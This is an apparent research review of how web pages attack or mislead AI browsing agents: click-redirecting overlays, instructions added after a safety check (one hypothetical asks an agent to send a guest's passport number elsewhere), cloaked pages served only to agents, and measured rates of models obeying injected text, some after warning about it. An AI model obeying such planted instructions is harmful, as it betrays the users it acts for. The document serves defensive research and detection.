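False alarms are probably a bigger problem in daily use. Pages change constantly as advertisements refresh and prices update, and the software cancels an action after any change it records, even one far from the button. On a page with a live share price, this could stop almost every click. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the check will cause unnecessary interruptions. They report how often the attacks failed, but they don't report how often the agent still completed its task.

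Comparing screenshots produces fewer alarms but misses more attacks. Xu's defence takes a new screenshot just before each click, compares it with the old one, particularly around the target, and checks for new windows. In the tests with Claude, it stopped all 180 attacks that used visible windows or pop-ups and raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials. It raised an alarm in only one of 45 trials with the transparent layer, and an unrelated animation caused that alarm. A check of the DOM is better suited to finding such a layer, but Jiang and colleagues' version ignores some style changes to limit false alarms, and neither study tested it against this attack.

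Other designs try to keep the agent's view up to date. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes NightWatch, which uses a small model to monitor the screen continuously. It interrupts the main model if a dialog box, an error or a different page appears, and cancels a click if its target has gone. The agent then restarts the step from the current screen. On 49 web tasks with changing pages, NightWatch raised the success rate from 39.5% to 44.2%. The tests included no attacks, so they show that it makes agents more reliable, but not whether it makes them secure.

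A browser could also stop the page from changing. In *Show HN*, a March 2026 post on a programmers' forum, a developer presented a modified version of Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is based on. The modified browser freezes a page's scripts and display after each action and sends the agent the frozen page. This would prevent an overlay from appearing before the agent clicks, but the website's server would keep running, so a ticket could sell out or a password could expire while the page was frozen.

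Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could instead accept an action together with a condition, such as "click this button only if it is still the same element in the same place". The browser would test the condition and click in a single step, so the page could not change in between. The condition would have to include everything that matters to the user, which for a purchase means the price as well as the button.

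Asking the user for approval, as Brave's researchers recommended after the Reddit attack, can lengthen the gap between the agent's look and its click. The user may take a minute to read the request, and the page can change in that time. The software should check the page again after the user approves.

### Adding an instruction after a safety check

The attacks by Jiang and colleagues and by Xu redirect an action without giving the model any instruction, so a filter that searches for hidden instructions would not detect them. Jiang and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their study, and in Xu's experiment the model reasons correctly about a harmless screen.

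An attacker could also use a delay to get an instruction past a safety check, as the timers on the reviewerpress page were apparently meant to do. None of these experiments tested this use, so it is an inference from how agents read pages. For example, a script could wait until a security tool has scanned a hotel's page. While the traveller's agent is choosing dates, the script would add a sentence telling AI systems to send the guest's passport number to another address, and the agent's next capture would include it.

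Changing a page to get past a safety check works only if the check and the agent read the page at different moments. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) describes a design that avoids this problem by giving a separate guard model the same screenshot and HTML that the agent receives at each step. The agent can act only if the guard approves or a person overrides it. The guard may still fail to recognise an instruction, but a script cannot add one between the two readings because both models use the same capture. A tool that scans the page only once, or loads its own copy, lacks this protection.

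Jiang and colleagues' check would catch some late instructions by accident. If the sentence appeared while the model was choosing a date, the software would record a change and cancel the click. But if it appeared after the click and before the next capture, the agent would receive it as part of the new page. The change would not look suspicious, because clicking a date is supposed to bring up new information.

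Reading the page again can expose the agent to a hidden instruction sooner. When NightWatch restarts a step because a dialog box has appeared, the main model receives the text in that box. This is the right response to a real error message, but the box could also contain an attacker's instruction. An agent that captures the page more often therefore needs a safety check on every capture.

An attacker could also combine the two uses of timing by adding a late overlay that redirects a click to a page with an injected instruction, which the agent would read at its next step. Jiang and colleagues note that a redirected click can lead an agent to content the attacker has chosen, but DYNWEB stops scoring at the click.

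## What 4,705 websites sent to visitors that said they were AI agents

JFrog and SPLX tested cloaking on sites they built themselves, so their tests could not show how many ordinary websites treat AI agents differently. In October 2026 Chen, Chen and Karray measured this on popular websites with a system they call Parallax.

The researchers started with the 10,000 highest-ranked domains on Tranco, a public list of popular websites. About a third returned no ordinary page to Chrome, for example because they only redirect visitors or carry technical traffic. After merging duplicates, such as the 137 country addresses of one search engine, the researchers had usable results for 4,705 sites. When their program identified itself as ChatGPT-User, 21% of the sites refused it and 5% sent it altered text. The other 74% sent it the same page they sent Chrome, apart from differences too small to count.

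### Eighteen requests for one page

Parallax requests each page 18 times in about a minute, all from the same computer. In the first request, the last and one at a random point in between, it identifies itself as Chrome. In each of the other 15, it poses as a different visitor. Eight of these visitors are AI agents and crawlers, and the others include search crawlers, Firefox and an invented research bot.

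Only the User-Agent string changes between requests, except that one visitor instead asks for the page in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links. The encryption settings stay the same because sites check those too. Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, describes learning this while testing *Time* magazine's website. When he used curl, a common download program, the site refused GPTBot, ChatGPT-User and Claude-User. He first attributed the refusals to a business strategy, but the site let all three in when he sent the same names from a Python program. After ruling out the headers, he concluded that the site was rejecting the combination of a bot's name and curl's encryption settings. Schmalbach (2026), in *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, reported refusals for two of those names two days later, possibly for the same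 reason.

### Allowing for ordinary changes

Two copies of a page can differ because a headline rotated or an advertisement changed. Parallax therefore measures how much the page changed between the first and last Chrome requests, and subtracts this from the difference between the agent's copy and Chrome's:

displacement = difference between the agent's copy and Chrome's − difference between the two Chrome copies

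The two pages in this table are invented. A difference of 0 means the texts are identical, and 1 means they have nothing in common. For simplicity, the agent's copy differs equally from both Chrome copies.

| Invented page | Agent's copy and Chrome's | Two Chrome copies | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel page | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| News front page | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

In the main tests, Parallax counted a page as altered if its displacement was above 0.05. It would flag the hotel page but not the news page. The news page's copies differ much more, but that page changes almost as much for Chrome.

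Displacement can miss a short addition, because a 12-word instruction on a 1,000-word page changes only about 1% of the text. Parallax therefore also counts the tokens (words or parts of words) in sentences that appear in neither Chrome copy. The threshold for this count was eight tokens on stable pages and up to 16 on pages that change a lot.

The Chrome request at a random point checks for false alarms. Parallax treats it like any other visitor, but the visitor hasn't changed, so any difference it flags is a mistake. It wrongly recorded refusals on 0.2% of sites and text changes on 0.9%. Without Parallax's correction, ordinary page changes would have looked like widespread cloaking. Counting every difference from the first Chrome copy flagged 7.2% of sites for the extra Chrome request and between 7.7% and 8.9% for the AI names.

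The researchers also tested Parallax on 1,480 pages they made from 40 articles. They removed, replaced or added text in the copies for AI visitors, and put some additions in comments, attributes, invisible characters or text hidden by styling. Parallax found 97% of the changes, including every instruction addressed to an AI system, and flagged no unaltered pages. It was weakest at detecting the removal of a few words, finding 42% of those changes. The shortest added text was 12 words, so the test does not show how well Parallax would find shorter instructions.

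### Who refuses AI agents

| Name the program gave | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered the text |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, as a check | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Invented research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| GPTBot | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8% | 4.1% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |

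Most refusals seem to depend on whether the site recognises the name as a bot's. Sites refused the imitation Googlebot about as often as ChatGPT-User, but refused the invented bot much less often. They altered the text for the invented bot nearly as often as for AI agents, usually by sending a shorter or simpler page, so only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the alteration rate appear to be specific to AI names.

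When the researchers requested every flagged page again four or five days later, 98.6% of the refusals of AI visitors and 90% of the alterations recurred. Of the 41 pages mistakenly flagged for Chrome, only five were flagged again.

Cloudflare and Akamai, which deliver pages for other sites and screen their visitors, serve 49% of the sites but account for 75% of the refusals. Sites behind Akamai refused the invented bot in 32% of cases and ChatGPT-User in 45%, which suggests that they block bots in general. Sites behind Cloudflare refused the invented bot in only 0.9% of cases but ChatGPT-User in 27%, so they probably have a rule about AI names. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare introduced separate categories in July 2026 for search crawlers, agents acting for a person and crawlers that collect training data.

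Sites seldom announce these refusals. They can use a public file called `robots.txt` to ask particular crawlers to stay away, but 88% of the refusals of ChatGPT-User and similar fetchers came from sites whose file made no such request. Liu, Luo and colleagues had seen the same pattern with Anthropic's crawlers in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025). The file also can't block a crawler that ignores it. OpenAI says these rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person has asked for the page, according to Search Engine Journal.

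Refusing bots can also save money. In Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*, one executive says the savings from reduced automated traffic can almost cover the cost of the blocking service.

The refusals may affect which sources an assistant can use. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found that 16.9% of reputable news sites blocked both Anthropic crawler names they tested, compared with 9.8% of misinformation sites.

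Refusals leave a large gap in the study of hidden instructions. About 1,000 sites sent no article to the imitation ChatGPT-User, so Parallax could not check whether they would send an altered page to the real ChatGPT-User.

### What happened when the real Claude asked

The researchers did not send their requests from AI companies' network addresses. To measure how much this affected the results, they used Claude's own fetch tool to request 180 pages from sites that had refused their imitation of it. The tool retrieved 77% of the pages and skipped another 14% because of `robots.txt` or a similar opt-out. The sites blocked only 2%. The tool also retrieved 95% of 60 other pages that the imitation had been able to open.

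Most of the sites were therefore refusing visitors that claimed to be Claude without proving it, rather than Claude itself. The 18% refusal rate for Claude-User greatly overstates how often a Claude user would be refused. The same may be true of ChatGPT and Perplexity, but the researchers did not test their fetchers.

This test mainly measured access. The researchers recorded whether Claude's tool received content, a block page or an error, but did not report whether the content matched Chrome's copy. If a site checked for Anthropic's IP addresses and sent an altered page only to the real Claude, the researchers would have counted that page as a success.

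### Prerendering

Some sites send crawlers more text than they send browsers for a harmless reason. A site that builds its pages with scripts can run those scripts on its own server for visitors that can't run them, a practice called prerendering. Google's *Dynamic rendering as a workaround* describes a server that recognises crawlers, usually by their User-Agent string, and passes their requests to a second program. That program runs the page's scripts and sends the crawler the finished HTML, while people still get the ordinary version.

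Google does not generally treat this as cloaking if both versions have similar content. Its example of cloaking is a site that shows a page about cats to people and a page about dogs to crawlers. Google discourages prerendering because running a second system adds work and cost.

Prerendering helps assistants that don't run scripts. In the library example, it would give the fetcher the word CEDAR, which is in a paragraph that a script builds. Chen, Chen and Karray found that 0.2% to 0.6% of sites prerendered pages for visitors using AI names, and 0.1% did so for the invented bot.

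Prerendering is also difficult to check without running scripts. Parallax's main tests downloaded only the initial HTML, so on these sites Chrome's copy was a nearly empty shell, while the agent's copy contained the whole article. Parallax labels this pattern as prerendering, but it has no text from Chrome to compare with the article. If a hotel added a false claim about an award to the agent's copy, the comparison could not distinguish it from the other sentences missing from Chrome's copy. An instruction addressed to an AI system would be easier to find, because the researchers searched the passages that only agents received for that kind of wording.

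### Text addressed to AI systems

Only four of the sites addressed AI systems in text that Chrome did not receive. A language model sorted every passage of at least 12 tokens that only agents received and flagged 177 sites, mostly because of block notices and sign-in requests. The researchers then read the suspicious passages, along with others that mentioned AI or sponsorship.

Two of the four sites had documentation written for coding agents, and another began its documentation with a note to AI readers. The fourth was a news publisher that sent agents advertising. Chen, Chen and Karray do not describe any of this text as an attempt to make an agent act against its user.

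The researchers also searched for phrases typical of prompt injection and of attempts to influence AI answers. On 77 sites, the copies sent to AI visitors contained such phrases, but 76 of those sites sent Chrome the same text. A scan that identified itself by only one name would have found nearly all of it. People may still not have been able to see the text, since styling may have hidden it. Searching for phrases turned up only one of the four sites that sent text only to agents. The researchers found the other three by reading.

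Sites more often address AI systems in public places that few people check. Nineteen sites did so in the Markdown versions of their pages, mostly to explain the version or point to an index. Three went further, including a company that told AI assistants how to describe it and which product categories not to include it in. Of the 6,648 domains that returned a page, 17% published `llms.txt`, a file that describes a site to language models. About 70 sites used this file to try to influence answers, for example by asking models to recommend a particular product.

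Such requests have a modest effect. The researchers tested 66 of them by asking six openly available models 118 questions, with the request either left in the file or removed. The share of answers that matched what the site's operator wanted rose from 50.0% without the request to 56.9% with it. Warning the models that text from the web was untrusted lowered both shares slightly, to 46.8% without the request and 53.5% with it, but barely changed the effect of the request.

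### Advertisements for agents at *Time*

Chen, Chen and Karray do not name the news publisher, but they connect it with Schmalbach's report about *Time*. According to The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026), the magazine began showing advertisements to AI agents on 28 July 2026. It lets in about 70 agents and gives them Markdown versions of its pages. The first advertisers were Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute.

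Schmalbach requested one *Time* health article under several names. As Chrome he received 303,235 bytes of HTML, and as ClaudeBot he received 13,409 bytes of Markdown. As Googlebot, Google's search crawler, he also received the ordinary HTML. That article had no advertisement, but the Markdown version of a list of inventions included questions and answers about Ally Bank, which the HTML version for people did not mention.

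Lane found advertisements on about a quarter of the pages he requested. They came straight after the headline and made up 41% to 70% of the page's data. A program that kept only the beginning of such a page could keep the advertisement and discard most of the journalism.

*Time* labels each advertisement as sponsored content at the top. Lane argues that a model may not see the label, because many AI systems split a long page into pieces and give the model only those that seem relevant. A piece from the middle of the advertisement would contain the bank's claims and *Time*'s web address, but no label. He infers this from how such systems work and does not report a case of an assistant repeating the claims as *Time*'s reporting.

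Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* describes how Mobian, the advertising technology company that makes the Markdown pages, writes each advertisement from the advertiser's brief. Mobian then asks AI search engines the same questions to see whether their answers have changed. *Time*'s chief operating officer, Mark Howard, said it was too early to know how AI systems would treat the advertisements. Mobian's chief executive later called the response "extremely positive" but gave no figures.

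Perplexity, which licenses *Time*'s journalism, objected to the advertisements. According to Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time’s ads served to AI agents, calling them ‘deceptive’*, it stopped them from influencing its search index and warned that publishers who use them could get a lower trust score. Perplexity did not explain how it blocked them or what it considers deceptive. Howard told The Media Copilot that *Time* had shown Perplexity both versions of a page side by side and still considered its approach the "most transparent and cleanest way" to present the information.

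Both positions have some basis. Anyone who reads the Markdown will see a clear label, but a person who asks an assistant about banks won't see it unless the assistant passes it on. Chen, Chen and Karray call the page the clearest case of agent-targeted cloaking they found. Like SPLX's inflated résumé, the advertisement makes claims but gives the model no instructions, so it is not an indirect prompt injection.

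### How the altered pages changed answers

An altered page matters to a user only if it changes what the assistant reports. Chen, Chen and Karray tested whether this happens, using 331 pages that Parallax had flagged as altered and 38 that had blocked the agent. Six openly available models summarised each page and answered a question about what the site offered, once from the copy sent to the agent and once from each of two copies sent to Chrome. Another model judged whether a user would get materially different information.

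The second Chrome copy was necessary because answers can change when nobody has treated the agent differently. For some models and kinds of page, up to 25% of answers changed materially between the two Chrome copies. The researchers subtracted this ordinary variation:

effect = share of answers changed by the agent's copy − share changed by the second Chrome copy

The effect is the percentage of answers that the agent's copy changed minus the percentage that the second Chrome copy changed. It was 61 to 78 percentage points where the site had removed text and 31 to 60 where it had replaced text. A second judge from a different company agreed with the first on 88% of comparisons.

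The effect was 83 to 100 points for refused pages, but this is less alarming than it looks because even a model that honestly reported that it could not open the page would have given the user materially different information. The figures for removed text show that the assistant's answer was incomplete, but they don't show that the site was trying to deceive anyone. They apply only to pages that Parallax had already flagged, which came from about one site in 20.

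### Pages whose scripts never ran

The main tests ran no scripts, so they measured only what servers sent, not the pages browsers would build from it. If a site sent everyone the same HTML, with a script that checked for signs of automation and then wrote an instruction into the page, Parallax would have received identical files whatever name it gave and recorded no difference. It would also have recorded no difference for the encoded text on the reviewerpress page, unless the server had sent the script only to certain visitors.

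Chen, Chen and Karray repeated some tests in headless and full Chrome, which both run scripts, but for these browsers they report only refusals. Of the 1,028 sites they could reach in every set-up, 19.3% refused full Chrome when it called itself ChatGPT-User. Among sites that accepted the full browser, 12.9% refused headless Chrome and 10.4% refused a simple download program, even though both gave an ordinary browser's name.

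The paper and its appendices give no figures for altered text in these browsers. The researchers did not compare the text a simple program received with the text in a browser, because running a page's scripts changes its text for every visitor. The study therefore does not show how many sites use scripts to give agents different text. The researchers also switched off the automation flag in the full browser, so a script that relied on the flag would have treated their program as a person.

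Parallax did not click, search or fill in forms, so it could not find text that a site adds only after a visitor acts. It would also have missed Brave's Reddit comment, because the comment was the same for everyone. The researchers requested only about three pages per domain, all within a short period in October 2026, so they would have missed altered pages elsewhere on a site.

Popular websites may also be the wrong place to look for attacks, because a scam page like reviewerpress is unlikely to rank among the top 10,000. The researchers also tested a sample of less popular domains, down to rank one million, and got usable results from 2,047 sites. Refusals of agents such as ChatGPT-User fell to between 7.8% and 10.9% in this sample. Even this sample would probably miss a scam page that is online for only a few days.

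Comparing page text between browsers after scripts had finished would address part of the problem. The researchers loaded about 24,000 pages in browsers to test for refusals, so they may already have some of the text needed.

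## A search of 1.2 billion archived pages and what it could not see

Parallax tested a few thousand sites, most of them popular, where scam pages are rare. Khodayari and colleagues covered far more of the web by searching archived copies of 1.2 billion pages for text telling AI systems to abandon their instructions. They then opened some of the matching pages in a browser, so this step covered only instructions that were already in the archived source.

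### An archive of initial HTML

The copies came from Common Crawl, a non-profit that downloads billions of pages a month and gives them away. Its October 2025 release contains 2.61 billion pages, which it collected in two weeks (Common Crawl, 2025). Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of that release.

Common Crawl's program, CCBot, doesn't run JavaScript. Search Engine Journal's *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI* (2026) warns site owners that content built by scripts leaves only "an empty shell" in the archive. Nagel, one of the organisation's engineers, explained in the talk *Common Crawl* (2023) that the archive keeps each server's response, including the headers, but not the images, style sheets and other files a page depends on. Separate script files are presumably missing too. The archive would therefore have MAPLE, WILLOW, BIRCH and ROWAN from the library's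 home page, but not CEDAR or ASPEN.

Archivists have known about this gap since at least 2015, when *Archiving Deferred Representations Using a Two-Tiered Crawling Approach* warned that crawlers without JavaScript were storing pages that looked less and less like what people saw. *Breaking Bad* (2023) compared pages with scripts switched on and off and found that at least half lost no substantial information without them. But that figure is for ordinary content, and someone hiding an instruction can choose to put it where crawlers won't find it.

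The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and reviewed the matches, because many came from articles about the subject. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. They found more through Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387. Of these, 7,887 were in HTTP headers and 4,608 were in HTML elements. The other 2,892 were in comments, page metadata and structured data such as JSON.

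### What a search of the source finds

This table applies what is known about the archive to the kinds of text in earlier sections, assuming that the instruction contains one of the phrases.

| Where the instruction is | Found? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed section, spoiler or tooltip already in the HTML | yes | the words are in the source |
| Readable sentence inside a script or data block in the page | yes | the words are in the source |
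| Paragraph that a script deletes on load | yes | CCBot saves the page before any deletion |
| Encoded text that a script decodes | no | the phrases don't match encoded text |
| Separate script file | no | the archive normally lacks the file |
| Text that a script requests as the page loads | no | CCBot never makes the request |
| Panel that requests its text on a click | no | CCBot never clicks |
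| Page that the server sends only to AI agents | no | CCBot gets the harmless page |

The search therefore covers much of the web text that appears only after a visitor acts, but little of the text that appears only after scripts run. For example, Brave's Reddit comment was probably in the page's source, so a search like this could find a similar comment on any site that lets CCBot in. It could have detected the reviewerpress scam only from the copies that the scammers left unencoded.

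Khodayari and colleagues found 318 injections in JavaScript comments and 1,716 in JSON, mostly in JSON-LD blocks. A search of displayed text would have missed nearly all of these. But an instruction in the source doesn't necessarily reach a model. The fetch tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI appear to delete everything inside script tags, which would remove most of the injections in JSON and JavaScript comments. The 7,887 header injections, just over half of the total, reach a model only if its developers pass the headers to it.

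The archive also contains text that most visitors don't see. Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl* quotes an investigation in *The Atlantic* by Reisner, who found that CCBot collects whole articles from some news sites with paywalls. These sites send everyone the full article, followed by a script that hides it from non-subscribers, and CCBot never runs the script. An instruction in the hidden part of such an article would be in the archive and could reach an AI fetcher, while most visitors would see only the opening paragraphs.

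Even an archive that ran scripts would miss pages served only to AI agents, because it would not have copies fetched under other names, like those Chen, Chen and Karray compared.

### Reloading the matches in a browser

In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues reopened the pages that had an injection in an HTML element. They loaded each page in headless Chrome, gave its scripts 30 seconds to run, and searched the DOM for the injected text. If the text was there, the software checked whether a person could have seen it.

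| Result | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Present but not visible | 2,703 | 58.7% |
| Visible | 236 | 5.1% |
| No longer present | 1,583 | 34.4% |
| Page could not be loaded | 86 | 1.9% |

Of the 2,939 injections still present, 92% were not visible. This is strong evidence that most of their writers did not expect people to read them, but the exact figure depends on a broad definition of "not visible".

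The check counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines set for ordinary text. Many people can read medium grey on white, which has a contrast of just under 4 to 1. The check also looked for elements outside the visible part of the window and found 1,802. Khodayari and colleagues do not describe scrolling down first, so some of these may have been ordinary text further down the page. Many injections met several of the conditions, so it is unclear how many counted as hidden for one of these reasons alone.

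The browser did not click or hover either, so the study would have counted an instruction in a collapsed answer that anyone could open as "not visible", just like one that no visitor could reveal. Only 281 of the injections used the `display` or `visibility` styles, which sites commonly use to close tabs and menus. This suggests that few were in ordinary collapsed sections, but spoilers can also hide text with colour or a covering layer, and the study did not count spoilers separately.

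Khodayari and colleagues did not load pages to check the other 10,779 injections, because browsers do not display headers, comments or structured data. They counted these as not visible, along with the 2,703 hidden ones, which gives their overall figure of about 87%. Some of the injections in JSON may not belong in that figure, because sites often send text as JSON and use a script to display it, as in the test of fetch tools. Only loading the pages would have shown whether this had happened.

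### Why an instruction might be gone

It is unclear why 1,583 of the instructions were missing. The simplest explanation is that someone had edited the pages in the roughly three months since the crawl. Khodayari and colleagues mention expired listings, changed forms and deleted content. A site could also have recognised headless Chrome as an automated visitor and sent it a different page, while still showing the instruction to others.

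To tell these apart, the researchers reloaded pages in a headful browser (one with a visible window) and checked them by hand. An instruction that reappeared would suggest that the site treats headless browsers differently. The researchers do not report how many instructions reappeared, or whether 1,583 is the number before or after this check.

Opening a page in an ordinary browser can't rule out every way a site might treat visitors differently. CCBot names itself in each request and, according to Nagel, does not disguise its network address. A site could therefore have sent the instruction only to known crawlers, which would make sense if its owner wanted to disrupt the collection of training data. Neither headless Chrome nor a person's browser would then receive the instruction, and the page would look as if someone had edited it.

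A script could also have removed the text. CCBot saved the initial HTML, but the reload examined the DOM 30 seconds after the page opened. An instruction like ROWAN, the library's deleted paragraph, would be missing from the DOM in every browser even though the server was still sending it. Khodayari and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. They could have tested for it by downloading the initial HTML again in January and searching it for the same words.

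They found that 93.1% of the pages' Internet Archive copies from three months before the October crawl already contained an injection, which suggests that injections usually last longer than three months. If pages lose injections about as slowly as they gain them, a loss of 34% in three months seems high. But the older copies included pages with injections in headers, which site owners may rarely change, whereas the reload covered only HTML elements, including those in short-lived job advertisements. The comparison gives reason to doubt that edits explain every missing instruction, but it can't show how many have another cause.

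### Google's scan of the same archive

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) also relied on Common Crawl. The researchers searched several monthly releases for common injection phrases, used Gemini to judge the intent of each match, and had people review the results. They had both the page source and the plain text that Common Crawl extracts from it. They describe the archive as mostly static websites and do not mention running scripts or reopening pages.

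The scan is best known for finding that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Because CCBot doesn't run scripts, that figure covers only instructions already in the page source. Instructions built by scripts could have increased faster, more slowly or not at all. If attackers had started moving their instructions into scripts, Google's count could have fallen while the number of attacks grew.

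The comparison between months is still useful because every release had the same blind spot. It would mislead only if the proportion of hidden instructions that scripts build had changed much in three months, or if the releases covered different kinds of site. But Google gives no absolute numbers, so a 32% rise could mean a few dozen more pages or several thousand.

Google also concluded that attackers had shown little sophistication, with few advanced attempts to steal data. The scan's blind spot could undermine this conclusion more than it does the growth figure. An attacker who encodes an instruction and delays it with a timer is likely to be more skilled than one who types it into the HTML, but the scan would find only the typed instruction. Google acknowledges that its method could miss uncommon wording and that the archive leaves out major social media sites, but it does not discuss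 scripts.

### The same page in four forms

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the form in which a model receives a page affects how often it follows an injected instruction. They randomly chose 100 distinct instructions from their collection, each with a page that contained it. They asked 13 models to summarise every page in four forms, for 5,200 runs in total, and read each answer to check whether the model had followed the instruction instead of summarising.

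The last column of this table is calculated from their figures. It leaves out the runs in which a model failed to produce a usable answer:

adjusted rate = share of runs that followed the instruction ÷ share of runs without an error

| Form of the page | Followed the instruction | Ended in an error | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
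| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Raw response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

The researchers' explanation is that plain text removes the signs that a sentence was hidden. In HTML, a model can see that the sentence is in a comment or is styled to be invisible, which may lead the model to distrust it. A snapshot also keeps some structure. When a program strips the tags, the sentence looks like any other on the page.

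Errors complicate this explanation because HTML and raw responses were often too long for a model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. A run that failed for this reason doesn't show that the model resisted the hidden instruction. The adjusted rates suggest that errors alone don't account for the difference, but the adjustment is rough because it assumes the failed runs would have turned out like the others. Length may also have affected runs that finished without errors, since one sentence is easier to overlook in a very long input.

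The snapshots are better evidence for the researchers' explanation, because they caused few errors and the models still followed instructions less than a third as often as with plain text. But a snapshot can leave out hidden text, as accessibility snapshots do with a closed section. The model would then never receive the instruction, and the low rate would have nothing to do with signs of hiding.

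The other forms have the same problem. An instruction in a header is in the raw response but not in the plain text, and software that extracts text normally drops comments. Khodayari and colleagues do not report how many of the 100 instructions each form contained. If some were missing from the plain text, models would have followed more than 3.9% of the instructions that reached them in plain text. A cleaner experiment would put the same visible words into every form and change only the markup around them.

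The models followed the instructions in 81 runs, and three small models accounted for 50 of those. With plain text, the small models followed them in 8.0% of runs, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The test included GPT-5.4 but no model from Anthropic or Google. Six times, a model warned that the page contained a malicious instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

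These results cover only summarization. The models had no tools, so an instruction to open another page or send someone a password could not have succeeded, even if a model had tried to follow it. Khodayari and colleagues note that agents with longer tasks could be either more or less susceptible.

The instructions were also crude. Many in the collection are requests for random numbers or a story about an animal, and the people who wrote them could not adjust them to a particular model. Adjusting injections in this way made them far more successful in Chen, Zhang and colleagues' tests on browser agents, so the low rates in the summarising test may be due as much to the wording of the instructions as to the models' ability to resist them.

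## Comparing several views of a page to find hidden instructions

The Common Crawl searches relied on one saved copy of each page. A company whose agent is about to read a page can load it in several ways, press its buttons and compare the results. This table compares five such checks across the three gates. Giving the model only the initial HTML, or only the displayed text, keeps some instructions from reaching it. The other checks look for suspicious text.

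| Check | Script-built text | Text behind a click | Text sent only to agents | Honest content it loses or flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the model only the initial HTML | kept out | kept out only if a click loads it | not kept out | pages that scripts build |
| Give the model only displayed text | kept out if hidden | kept out until a click reveals it | kept out if hidden | closed answers, menus, labels for screen readers |
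| Open everything, then scan | found if it appears in time | found if one click reveals it | found only if the site takes the scanner for an agent | help text and other instructions for people |
| Compare an agent's copy with a browser's | found if both run scripts and get different text | missed unless both click | found | prerendered pages, rotating headlines |
| Record how each passage arrived | labelled | labelled once someone clicks | not labelled | pages that scripts build, live updates |

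The entries are based on how browsers and servers work, not on a test of all five checks on the same pages. They also assume that a scanner recognises any instruction in the text it reads, which real detectors often fail to do.

### Giving the model less to read

An agent that receives only the initial HTML would not get the copies that the reviewerpress page's scripts decoded, but its user would lose everything that scripts add. The agent would still receive closed sections and deleted text like ROWAN.

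Keeping only displayed text works better on sites built with scripts, because the browser has already run them. How much hidden text this removes depends on the test for "displayed". The browser's `innerText` property keeps white text on a white background, and would also keep a spoiler in black on black. In Parallax, Chen, Chen and Karray used a stricter test that checked the size, position, clipping and contrast of each piece of text. Parallax kept the hidden text separately, along with comments, image descriptions and fallback text, so the researchers could search all of it too.

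An agent needs some of the text this filter removes. A button may show only a magnifying glass, with the word "Search" in a label for screen readers. Without that label, the agent may not know what the button does. The filter also removes a hotel's cancellation terms if they are in a closed section, but the agent can still get them by opening the section.

The filter also mostly removes instructions that detectors would have found anyway. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) compared how well more than 20 models and settings detected instructions in different parts of a page. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless pages passed. It averaged 91.6% for instructions in hidden form fields and 90.9% for those in HTML comments, but only about 75% for those worked into visible paragraphs, which the filter leaves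 in place.

### Opening everything before the scan

A scanner that reads the whole DOM already has the text of collapsed sections, so clicking to open parts of a page helps only when the click creates or loads text, like ASPEN in the library's panel.

The main difficulty is that pressing a button can have real effects. A scanner that presses every button on a hotel's page might book a room. It can press more freely if it isn't logged in, but the site may then show it different text than it shows the user's agent. Opening one panel may also close another, so the scanner has to read the page after every click. Testing 20 buttons one at a time takes 20 clicks, but an attacker can make the instructions appear only after two different buttons are pressed in order, and there are 380 such pairs. A site could also notice a scanner that presses everything within seconds, since neither people nor ordinary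 agents do that.

Opening panels doesn't itself produce false alarms, unless the scanner treats text as suspicious because it was closed.

A simpler approach is to rescan the page after each click the agent makes, before its next action. The scanner then covers exactly the panels the agent opens, using the agent's own login. Perplexity's BrowseSafe works this way, checking the output of each page-reading tool during a task.

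### Requesting the page twice

Chen, Chen and Karray recommend that AI search products also request each page as a browser would, and flag any text that appears only in the copy served to the agent. This would have flagged JFrog's demand and SPLX's inflated résumé, but not Brave's Reddit comment.

The comparison needs more than two requests because pages change on their own. When the researchers used only one browser copy, or ignored the page's ordinary variation, they had to raise the threshold to keep false alarms rare, and the share of planted changes they found fell from 97% to 77%. Parallax takes about a minute per page, so it suits occasional audits better than checks made while a user waits for an answer.

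Both copies must also come from the same kind of software. If a fetcher collects one copy and a browser the other, every script-built paragraph will show up as a difference. The two requests should come from different network addresses. The agent's request has to come from the AI company's usual addresses, because a site that checks them may otherwise withhold the special page. The browser's request should come from somewhere else, because a site that recognises the company's addresses could send the special page both times, leaving no difference to detect.

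Even a careful comparison flags a lot of legitimate text. Some sites, for example, send agents a prerendered page, a Markdown version or a request to sign in. A person or another model still has to decide which differences matter.

### What carries over from phishing investigations

Phishing investigators already compare copies in this way. A phishing page imitates a site such as a bank's to steal passwords, and many show harmless content to visitors that look like a security company's crawler. A crawler can expose the difference by requesting the same page under several identities.

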